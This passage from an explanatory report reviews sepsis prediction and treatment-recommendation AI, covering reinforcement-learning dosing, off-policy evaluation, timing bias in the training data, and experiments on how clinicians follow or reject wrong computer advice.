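Even a correct alert may come too late. The median warning before sepsis onset ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four health systems, but onset here means the moment when the record meets a formal definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. By that average, an alert three hours before onset would come four hours after the clinicians would have started treatment.

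A hospital can't assume that results from elsewhere will hold for its own patients. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that Epic's model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Other companies' and researchers' models are also less accurate in new settings. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a research model built from American intensive care records had an AUROC of 0.84 on similar American data and 0.67 in Berlin.

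### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Test results usually make it clearer within a day or two whether an alert was right. There is no such test for a dose, because if a patient gets 1,000 mL of fluid and dies, nobody can find out what 500 mL would have done.

Reinforcement learning software normally improves through trial and error, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from existing data, explains that safety concerns largely rule this out with patients. The AI Clinician therefore learned from past records. It treats each intensive care stay as a sequence of four-hour windows. Each window has a state, which summarises the patient's condition from measurements such as blood pressure and lactate, and an action, which is one of the 25 dose combinations. The reward is positive if the patient survived the stay and negative if they died.

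From these sequences, the algorithm estimates how often each dose led from one state to another. It then works backwards from the outcomes, using this rule:

value of a dose now = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the best dose in the next window

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a death three days (18 windows) away counts for 83% of its weight. Once every dose in every state has a value, the recommender proposes the highest-valued dose for the patient's current state. Its policy is the set of these choices, one for each state.

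For example, suppose 60% of patients in a certain state were stable four hours after a high vasopressor dose and 40% were still in shock. After a low dose, the figures were 40% and 60%. If stable patients have a 90% chance of survival and those in shock have a 50% chance, the high dose is worth 0.74 and the low dose 0.66, ignoring the discount, so the recommender would propose the high dose.

Advice based on comparing patients who got a high dose with patients who got a low one is sound only if the two groups were otherwise alike. Nguyen and colleagues write that these systems depend on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which is rarely true. Doctors act on things they never write down. They might give less vasopressor to a patient who is plainly dying and whose family has asked for comfort care, and low doses would then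 be associated with death in the records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme example, in which healthy people don't take drugs, so a naive algorithm identifies drugs as a cause of death.

Developers also have to decide what earns a reward. OVISS recommends when to give vasopressin, a vasopressor that doctors add to norepinephrine. Its reward function subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 point for a reduction in norepinephrine dose, so before discounting, twenty reductions count as much as avoiding one death. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to such studies for clinicians, notes that these weights were not calibrated empirically and that the small rewards can add up and distort the policy.

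### Scoring a policy without trying it

Before anyone tests a recommender on patients, its developers need to estimate whether it would do better than doctors. They use off-policy evaluation, which takes records of patients whom doctors treated without the recommender and estimates how those patients would have fared if the doctors had followed its advice.

One approach, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients who received the recommended dose. If doctors gave that dose to 20 of 100 similar patients and the recommender would have given it to all 100, each of the 20 outcomes counts five times. These weights multiply from one window to the next. If the doctor's dose matched the recommended one in half of all windows, at random, only about one three-day stay in 262,000 would match throughout. The result can then depend on a few unusual patients.

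Another approach, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a model to predict the outcome of the recommended doses. It can use every patient's records, but it becomes unreliable when the recommender proposes doses that doctors rarely gave to patients in that condition, and a recommender that proposed only the usual doses would add little.

### Errors of timing

Both methods also assume that the records show events in the right order, but grouping data into four-hour windows can scramble that order. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reports that most recent studies of this kind divide patient data into fixed windows, typically of four hours.

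A patient might have a mean arterial pressure of 55 mm Hg at 8:00 in the morning. The doctor starts norepinephrine at 8:30, and the pressure then stays at 75 until noon. The average from 8:00 to noon is 72.5. If the developers use that average as the patient's state, the doctor appears to have given norepinephrine to someone with an acceptable blood pressure, because the state already includes the effect of the drug that the algorithm is supposed to be choosing. Frost and colleagues call this look-ahead bias and cite work by Tang and colleagues that examines it in more detail.

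Because of this bias, the algorithm could undervalue norepinephrine for the patients who need it. Patients who respond to the drug would not appear in the low-pressure group, because their average pressures look normal. Those who remain at 55 after treatment would mostly be patients for whom the drug failed, and many of them would die.

Using the previous window's average instead creates a different error. The data might show a normal pressure of 80 for the four hours before eight o'clock, then norepinephrine, then an average of 72.5. The drug seems to have lowered the blood pressure. Frost and colleagues show a similar reversal in simulated diabetes patients, where a rise in insulin appears to come before the meal that prompted it.

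The simulator also let them compare the results of off-policy evaluation with what actually happened to the simulated patients, which nobody can do in intensive care. They trained several algorithms on the original records and on averaged versions, then had each one control the simulated patients' insulin. Training on the original timings gave the best results, two-hour averages did worse, and four-hour averages did worse still. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate for the original data, but for the averaged data it predicted 1.5-fold to threefold improvements from policies that did no better, and sometimes worse, than the one that generated the records.

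That result came from simulated diabetes patients, who had far fewer measurements than real patients in intensive care, so the size of the effect in sepsis is uncertain. The evidence from sepsis records is less clear. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared time windows of one, two, four and eight hours. The pattern varied with how the policies were trained, but the best and most stable policies came from one-hour and two-hour windows. The study relied on off-policy evaluation, so it can't establish which policies would be best for patients.

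Developers may not notice the problem either. According to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the simulator study, standard retrospective checks cannot detect it if the test data were averaged in the same way. The paper adds that a falsely optimistic score could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too early.

### Which faults a clinician could notice

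A clinician can check an alert against the patient's condition. A nurse can repeat the vital signs, and a doctor can look for a source of infection and order a lactate test. If the screen shows when the alert fired, the doctor can also see whether she had already ordered cultures by then.

It is much harder to notice an alert that should have fired and didn't. Unless the screen distinguishes a low score from a missing one, a patient with no blood count looks the same as a patient at low risk. The score is little help, because it is not a percentage risk and its meaning varies between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta one of 37, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

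A doctor can catch a recommended dose that is based on a wrong input, such as yesterday's lactate or a mistyped weight, or one that is dangerous for a reason she knows about, such as heart failure. But if the software recommends 750 mL of fluid when she had planned 500 mL, no examination will show whether the extra 250 mL reflects a real pattern in past patients, a poorly chosen reward or a four-hour average that doesn't show the order of events. An explanation of which measurements led to the dose wouldn't help much, since the measurements may all be correct.

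Doctors won't discover such faults through experience either. Suppose that following the recommender raised mortality from 22% to 25%. A trial would need about 3,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a doctor on a ward has far fewer patients and no comparison group.

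## How often do clinicians follow wrong computer advice?

Clinicians could catch much wrong advice by looking again at the patient or the scan. Researchers have tested how often they do this, mostly in areas of medicine where the right answer is easier to establish than in sepsis. The results vary widely. In one experiment, clinicians were 11 percentage points less accurate with misleading advice than with no advice. In another, inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice.

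### What makes over-reliance more likely

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 papers selected from 13,821 across several fields. Most research found that decision support improved performance overall but introduced new errors. Heavy workload, time pressure and difficult tasks affected over-reliance by straining people's attention. Trust in the system and confidence in one's own judgement also affected it. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, people rely on technology less as their experience and self-confidence grow, but long familiarity with a system can make them doubt their own instincts.

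Not every experiment supports this list. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both commission and omission errors among people using prescribing software, but harder tasks and interruptions made no difference. Divided attention is more clearly linked to complacency, or failing to monitor a system closely enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors at the end of a shift and when the system has usually been reliable.

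According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026), ambiguity and time pressure may increase both the need for decision support and the risk of relying on it too much. A hospital can't easily remove these conditions, because they are often the reason it bought the software.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested category beside it, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

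| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Average score on the 12 misleading cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. However, the experiment only compared wrong suggestions with right ones, and nobody read the images unaided. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 60% alone, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20.

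Experience helped readers resist wrong suggestions in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, and in some scans the software had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable when reading alone but only 23% when they could see the false marks. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times, and they did at least as well as the other groups when the AI's suggestion was right. Each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings.

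Other results conflict on whether experience protects clinicians from following wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experienced physicians stayed accurate when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to the AI more. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

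Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag something. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. Still, omission errors like these matter for sepsis alerts, because a patient without an alert may get less attention than they would on a ward with no software.

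### A model that researchers biased on purpose

Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan ran a much larger experiment, published in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's ratings of how likely each condition was. For three of the six, the ratings came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

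Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap over the chest X-ray marking the areas that had most influenced the model. If clinicians can use such explanations to recognise bad reasoning, the heatmaps should have made them less likely to follow the biased models' wrong advice.

| Advice | Change in accuracy from the unaided 73%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no heatmap | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, with heatmap | +4.4 |
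| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 |

On balance, the biased model turned about one judgement in nine from right to wrong. Heatmaps reduced this loss of accuracy by about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 3 points worse to 7 points better. These explanations may have helped a little, but they did not undo the loss.

Clinicians have to draw several conclusions from a heatmap to benefit from it. For patients over 80, the biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was treating signs of age as evidence of pneumonia, disregard its rating, and diagnose the patient without it. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. Even then, they still have the hard part left to do, because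 a heatmap doesn't show what is actually wrong with the patient.

Without heatmaps, clinicians' accuracy rose 2.9 percentage points with the ordinary model and fell 11.3 with the biased one. By a rough estimate, the gains and losses would cancel out if about one in five of a model's ratings were biased in this way. A model that failed like this for one patient in ten would still raise average accuracy, but if the bias concerned age, the oldest patients would bear most of the harm, and a hospital that checked only the average would miss it.

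### Doctors with a chatbot

A language model usually gives reasons for its advice in fluent prose, which may make its errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. The researchers gave one group the recommendations unaltered and inserted serious errors into three of the six for the other group.

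Blinded assessors gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second group 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of the first group's cases and 76.1% of the second's. The second group's averages include cases with sound advice as well as those with planted errors. If both groups did equally well on sound advice, the second group's leading diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

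The doctors were free to ignore the chatbot, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it. The effect on those doctors was therefore probably larger than the group average. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the set-up with 72 trained doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Doctors who saw only the model's recommendations scored 7.6 points lower than those who also saw a warning signal about how reliable each recommendation was. Both groups received planted errors, so the trial measures the value of the warnings, not the full harm of the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a larger simulated study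 of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with incorrect advice than with no advice.

Doctors also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it the wrong questions, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions; the trial didn't test which. The medical reference service epocrates, summarizing the research, reports that aversion to algorithms appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly expert decision-makers. Experts may therefore resist wrong advice partly because they resist advice in general, although the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment showed no sign of performing worse because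 of it.

### How a suggestion changes a diagnosis

Suppose an 84-year-old man arrives breathless, with swollen ankles and a slight fever. A doctor without software would probably consider both pneumonia and heart failure. But if the screen shows a high rating for pneumonia before the examination, the doctor may start by asking only whether he has pneumonia. The fever fits, and so does a hazy patch on the X-ray, though fluid from a failing heart can look much the same.

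The doctor then stops investigating too early. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, quote the psychologist Linda Skitka's conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information" or to think in depth about all the available information. In this example, the doctor never examines the ankles or orders the blood test for heart failure, so misses the evidence against the suggestion.

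To disagree with the software's rating, a doctor would have to reopen the question, order another test, wait for the result and perhaps defend the decision to a colleague, whereas accepting the rating takes no extra time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. They may also feel less need to verify it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of eye specialists' cases in which clinicians became more confident with a chatbot's help, even when it had led them to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

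In the eye-tracking study, the readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, which fits the idea that bad advice disrupts the search for evidence. The evidence that the suggestion must come first is weaker. In a randomised trial that compared the two orders, 70 clinicians averaged 85% when the AI's suggestion came first, 82% when it came second, and 75% without any AI. The difference between the two orders was negligible, but the trial measured overall accuracy, so order could still matter in the minority of cases where the advice is wrong.

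Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so the effect does not depend on any special faith in computers. A senior colleague's mistaken opinion over the phone can mislead a junior doctor just as a computer's can. But one faulty program can repeat its mistake for every similar patient in hundreds of hospitals.

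### Does regular use erode skill?

Clinicians who rely on software might also become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps, growths in the bowel, in late 2021. The software was on only on some days, so the same doctors still did examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

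Before computer assistance was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without assistance, a fall of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study can't establish that the software caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was missing from the records of more than a third of patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind,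 hardly changed, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half.

Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of practice seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to the software drawing a box around anything suspicious. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by switching the software off for several months and testing whether detection recovers quickly. Under either explanation, an adenoma missed while the software is off is equally harmful to the patient.

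Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill in a literature search that ended in August 2026. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy a "reassuring signal". Doctors might learn from software that keeps pointing out what they overlooked, but they could learn to work well with it and still do worse when it is unavailable.

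### How far do these results apply to sepsis?

Most of these experiments used simulated tools and put no patients at risk. Clinicians might be more careful with real patients, or less careful because they have less time. Schwartz and colleagues cite evidence from actual care, where electrocardiograph machines had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. That acceptance rate is well below the failure rate in the mammography experiment, but it is still high given that a trained doctor can check the reading against the tracing.

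The experiments also contain far more errors than most diagnostic software would make, because researchers need enough errors to measure their effect. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the mammography test cases, for example. If only 5% had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the inexperienced group's overall accuracy would have been about 77% instead of 62%. But people check a reliable system less, so the radiologists might have followed a larger share of the wrong suggestions.

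Most sepsis alerts are false alarms, so nurses don't get a run of correct advice like the ten suggestions that built the radiologists' trust. The mammography result therefore probably overstates how readily nurses believe an alert. But few patients without an alert have sepsis, so staff could reasonably come to trust the absence of one. For this reason, the small experiment on cancers that the software missed may be the most relevant to sepsis alerts.

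Treatment recommenders resemble the chatbot in the chatbot trial, since both propose answers that are hard to check. But that trial used written cases with fixed facts and a known diagnosis, while a sepsis patient's condition changes from hour to hour and the best dose is often unknown. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence on language models comes from static cases. Its own trial used live simulated consultations, in which doctors received suggestions while still questioning the patient, and also found a sign of over-reliance.

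Clinicians have more chances to correct a mistake when care continues for hours. A second lactate result or a nurse on the next shift may show that the first diagnosis was wrong. But each step can also add to diagnostic momentum and make the mistake harder to question. Some treatments are easier to reverse than others. A doctor can stop an unnecessary antibiotic the next morning, but by then two litres of fluid may have left a patient with heart failure needing a ventilator.

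## What do intensive care doctors do with wrong advice on sepsis treatment?

Intensive care doctors reject most treatment advice that is dangerously wrong, but some still shift their decisions towards wrong advice that looks reasonable. Two groups ran the main experiments, one in Pittsburgh and one at Imperial College London, where researchers developed the AI Clinician. Participants made treatment decisions for written cases, past patients' records or a mannequin, so no patient was at risk.

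### Ignoring, following and negotiating

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatment for four past patients. Each clinician decided one case without help and three with advice from a rebuilt copy of the AI Clinician. The researchers picked moments when the software's advice differed from what most doctors had done for similar patients. Nobody can say whether the advice or the usual treatment was right, so the study shows how clinicians handle unexpected advice but not how often they make errors.

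Clinicians could start or increase fluid and vasopressor, reduce or stop them, or leave them unchanged, choosing separately for each. They made the same choice as the software on both treatments in about 42% of decisions with advice, compared with 33% without it. Each version of the screen produced only 24 decisions, so the gap is about two decisions per version and could easily be chance.

Clinicians agreed with the majority of senior doctors in 63% of unaided decisions but only 50% of advised ones. Of the 36 advised decisions that departed from the senior doctors' choice, only 6 fully matched the software's advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the recordings suggest they arose because many clinicians followed only part of the advice.

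| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never changed a decision because of the advice |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice completely or decided alone |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

The 12 negotiators made 36 decisions with advice. The advice had no influence on half of them, and in 14 they accepted it for either fluid or the vasopressor, but not both. One agreed with the software's plan in general but would have given the fluid first, adding the vasopressor only if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. Another said, "I think it's a coin toss anyway," and accepted the software's vasopressor, but would have tried fluid if there had been no advice.

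Clinicians who ignored the advice sometimes doubted themselves because of it. Others lost patience with the software. When it proposed a vasopressor for a woman whose blood pressure one senior doctor did not consider low, the doctor said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." The doctor may have been wrong, because some evidence favours starting vasopressors early. Eight of the clinicians expected the software to repeat the guidelines, so advice that improved on them would have looked wrong to these clinicians.

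Some patients' advice came with an explanation, one version of which listed the five measurements that had most influenced how the software classified the patient. Clinicians rated advice with this list as more useful than advice without it. They also said it increased their confidence more, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but they followed it no more often. The explanations always came with the later patients, so growing familiarity with the software might account for some of the better ratings.

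### How far advice moves a dose

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors for exact doses, because a choice between "increase" and "decrease" hides small changes. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, four of them for practice, and set the fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw what other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with the five measurements behind it. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare the doses.

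| Extra information | Average shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. They include movement in either direction, so chance differences between groups of doctors probably inflate them a little. An extra 90 mL an hour for a day would give the patient more than two extra litres.

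Adding the explanation made no appreciable difference. Several doctors commented that the measurements it listed made little physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma, because such software is appealing for its potential to find patterns doctors don't recognise, but an accurate explanation of such a pattern may not persuade them.

Doctors' opinions of the software were a poor predictor of how they used it. Consultants rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.2 out of 5 on average, and less senior doctors at 2.6, yet the advice had changed the doses they chose. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed the explained advice no more closely than the others did. A hospital would therefore learn little from asking its staff whether they rely on a recommender.

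The advice also changed how much doctors' prescriptions varied. When the recommended dose was higher than doctors' usual dose, prescriptions varied more, perhaps because only some doctors followed the advice. When it was lower, they varied less, possibly because a dose can't fall below zero. A hospital that buys a recommender to standardise care could therefore end up with more variation for some patients.

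This experiment measured how much the software influenced doctors, not whether their decisions were correct. A doctor who gave 90 mL more because of the software may have helped or harmed the patient.

### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would reject clearly harmful advice, which researchers wrote for the study. The 38 intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. A screen then displayed a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and the doctor could revise the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about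 to carry it out automatically.

Each doctor received six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses of fluid, vasopressor or both. One would have greatly raised the vasopressor dose of a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. Sepsis has no agreed correct doses to check these labels against, so the team first tried the cases on other intensive care doctors. Their judgements matched the labels 93% of the time, according to a companion paper on the same experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024).

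| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in the doctor's fluid dose (mL per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in the doctor's vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The paper's abstract says that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe advice, a higher figure because it includes cases where they would not have stopped the recommendation but did ask for a senior opinion, which would probably have led someone to stop it. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, doctors stopped about 63, asked for a senior opinion on about 7, and let about 6 through unchecked.

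Junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than senior doctors (79% against 83%), a difference that could be due to chance. The juniors asked for help far more often (70% of the time against 28%). Safety therefore depended partly on having someone to ask, which is less certain at night.

A doctor can reject a recommended dose and still move towards it. Suppose a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50, says the recommendation must be stopped, and then prescribes 0.18. This would count as a successful rejection in the experiment, although the bad advice had nearly doubled the dose. Something like this may have happened, because unsafe advice shifted vasopressor doses by 0.08 on average. The doctors' final doses were still far from the unsafe ones, but the share of the distance they moved did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.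 It is somewhat reassuring that the doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most also tended to ask for a second opinion.

Doctors also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. Stopping them wasn't necessarily a mistake, since "safe" only meant that the dose was not extreme, and a doctor could reasonably prefer a different one.

### The nurse's prompting, and where the doctors looked

For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping it. The doctor's decision stayed the same in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, the doctors, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe recommendation but agreed to let it go ahead. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen. The nurse also had no power over the doctors, so the result is little guide to how they would respond to pressure from a consultant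 or a hospital protocol.

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. They looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, almost entirely because they looked more at the recommendation. They did not look significantly more at the four explanations beside it, which included the most influential measurements and the predicted effect on mortality. They also did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin more often than after safe advice.

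Most of the doctors evidently recognised a dangerous dose without investigating further. They had just examined the patient and settled on a dose themselves, so they only had to compare it with the recommended one. This would work less well for a doctor who saw the recommendation first.

The result is weak evidence against explanations in general. Nagendran and colleagues showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so closer reading could not have revealed a fault specific to the unsafe dose. The study also had too few doctors to detect a modest difference in attention. It did repeat one finding from the computer experiment, because doctors' opinions of how useful an explanation was were unrelated to how much they looked at it.

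### A recommender that does worse on hard cases

Doctors need less advice in simple cases. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians who discussed a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for the first round of fluid and more open to it for later, harder decisions. Five people are too few to represent the profession, but doctors also disagree most about fluid and vasopressor choices in complicated patients.

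In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues first checked whether a recommender performed well in such cases. Unlike the AI Clinician, their software finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, divides them among 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate. If the 100 were spread evenly, each death rate would be based on only about eight patients.

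The researchers used importance sampling to test the software on the records of 6,928 patients who were not in its training data. The score adds 15 points for survival and subtracts 15 for death, with small adjustments as organ function improves or worsens.

| Patients | Software's estimated advantage over the doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| High organ-failure score | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |
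| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| Plausible treatments that differ widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Abnormal results in several organ systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |

Overall, the software's choices scored better than the doctors'. In the last three groups they scored worse, though each interval includes zero, so the doctors may not have been better. The drop compared with other patients was statistically significant for the last two groups. Severe illness alone did not seem to cause the drop, since the software's advantage was nearly as large for patients with high organ-failure scores. A hospital that bought the software based only on the overall result would not know that it was weakest where doctors most wanted help.

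These estimates share the usual faults of testing a policy on old records, including the errors of timing that four-hour blocks can cause.

### One recommendation, several options, or a warning

The team then tested the same software's advice on 228 American critical care physicians, most of whom worked at university hospitals and rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. The physicians treated four to six complex written cases based on real patients. In one case, a 71-year-old man with heart failure, failing kidneys and an infected gallbladder was on a ventilator and two vasopressors. He had received three litres of fluid in a day and his oxygen needs were rising. A doctor might continue the fluid, stop it, give a diuretic to remove some, or start withdrawing the vasopressors.

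Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five experienced intensive care doctors had rated them all in advance, without seeing the software's output, from most likely to harm the patient to most likely to help. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating for that case. Each case had one to four such treatments.

Each physician saw the software's advice in one of three formats, assigned at random. The first gave a single recommended treatment. The second listed the two or three options with the lowest predicted death rates as treatments to consider. The third listed up to three options with the highest predicted death rates as treatments to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. The researchers expected the two less direct formats to protect physicians from bad advice by making them decide for themselves.

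| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors did not perform significantly better with any format of advice than without advice. The single recommendation came closest, with a lead of nine percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, also found no significant improvement. A supplementary analysis did favour the single recommendation over no advice. It adjusted for the quality of the advice in each case and counted any treatment the experts considered good enough.

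Giving doctors a single recommendation worked significantly better than showing them options to avoid, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. It also did better than showing them options to consider, but that difference could be due to chance. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that simple advice lets doctors give more attention to the patient. Some physicians who saw several options complained that the options contradicted each other, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do.

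The last column, which is the most relevant to who decides, shows that physicians who had simply approved each recommended treatment would have made an optimal decision less than a third of the time, well below their rate without advice. Deference would have been harmful in these cases, unlike in the earlier worked example, where the system was more accurate than the clinician. The physicians who saw a recommendation did far better than they would have by always approving it, so many of them must have departed from it.

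### Advice adaptation

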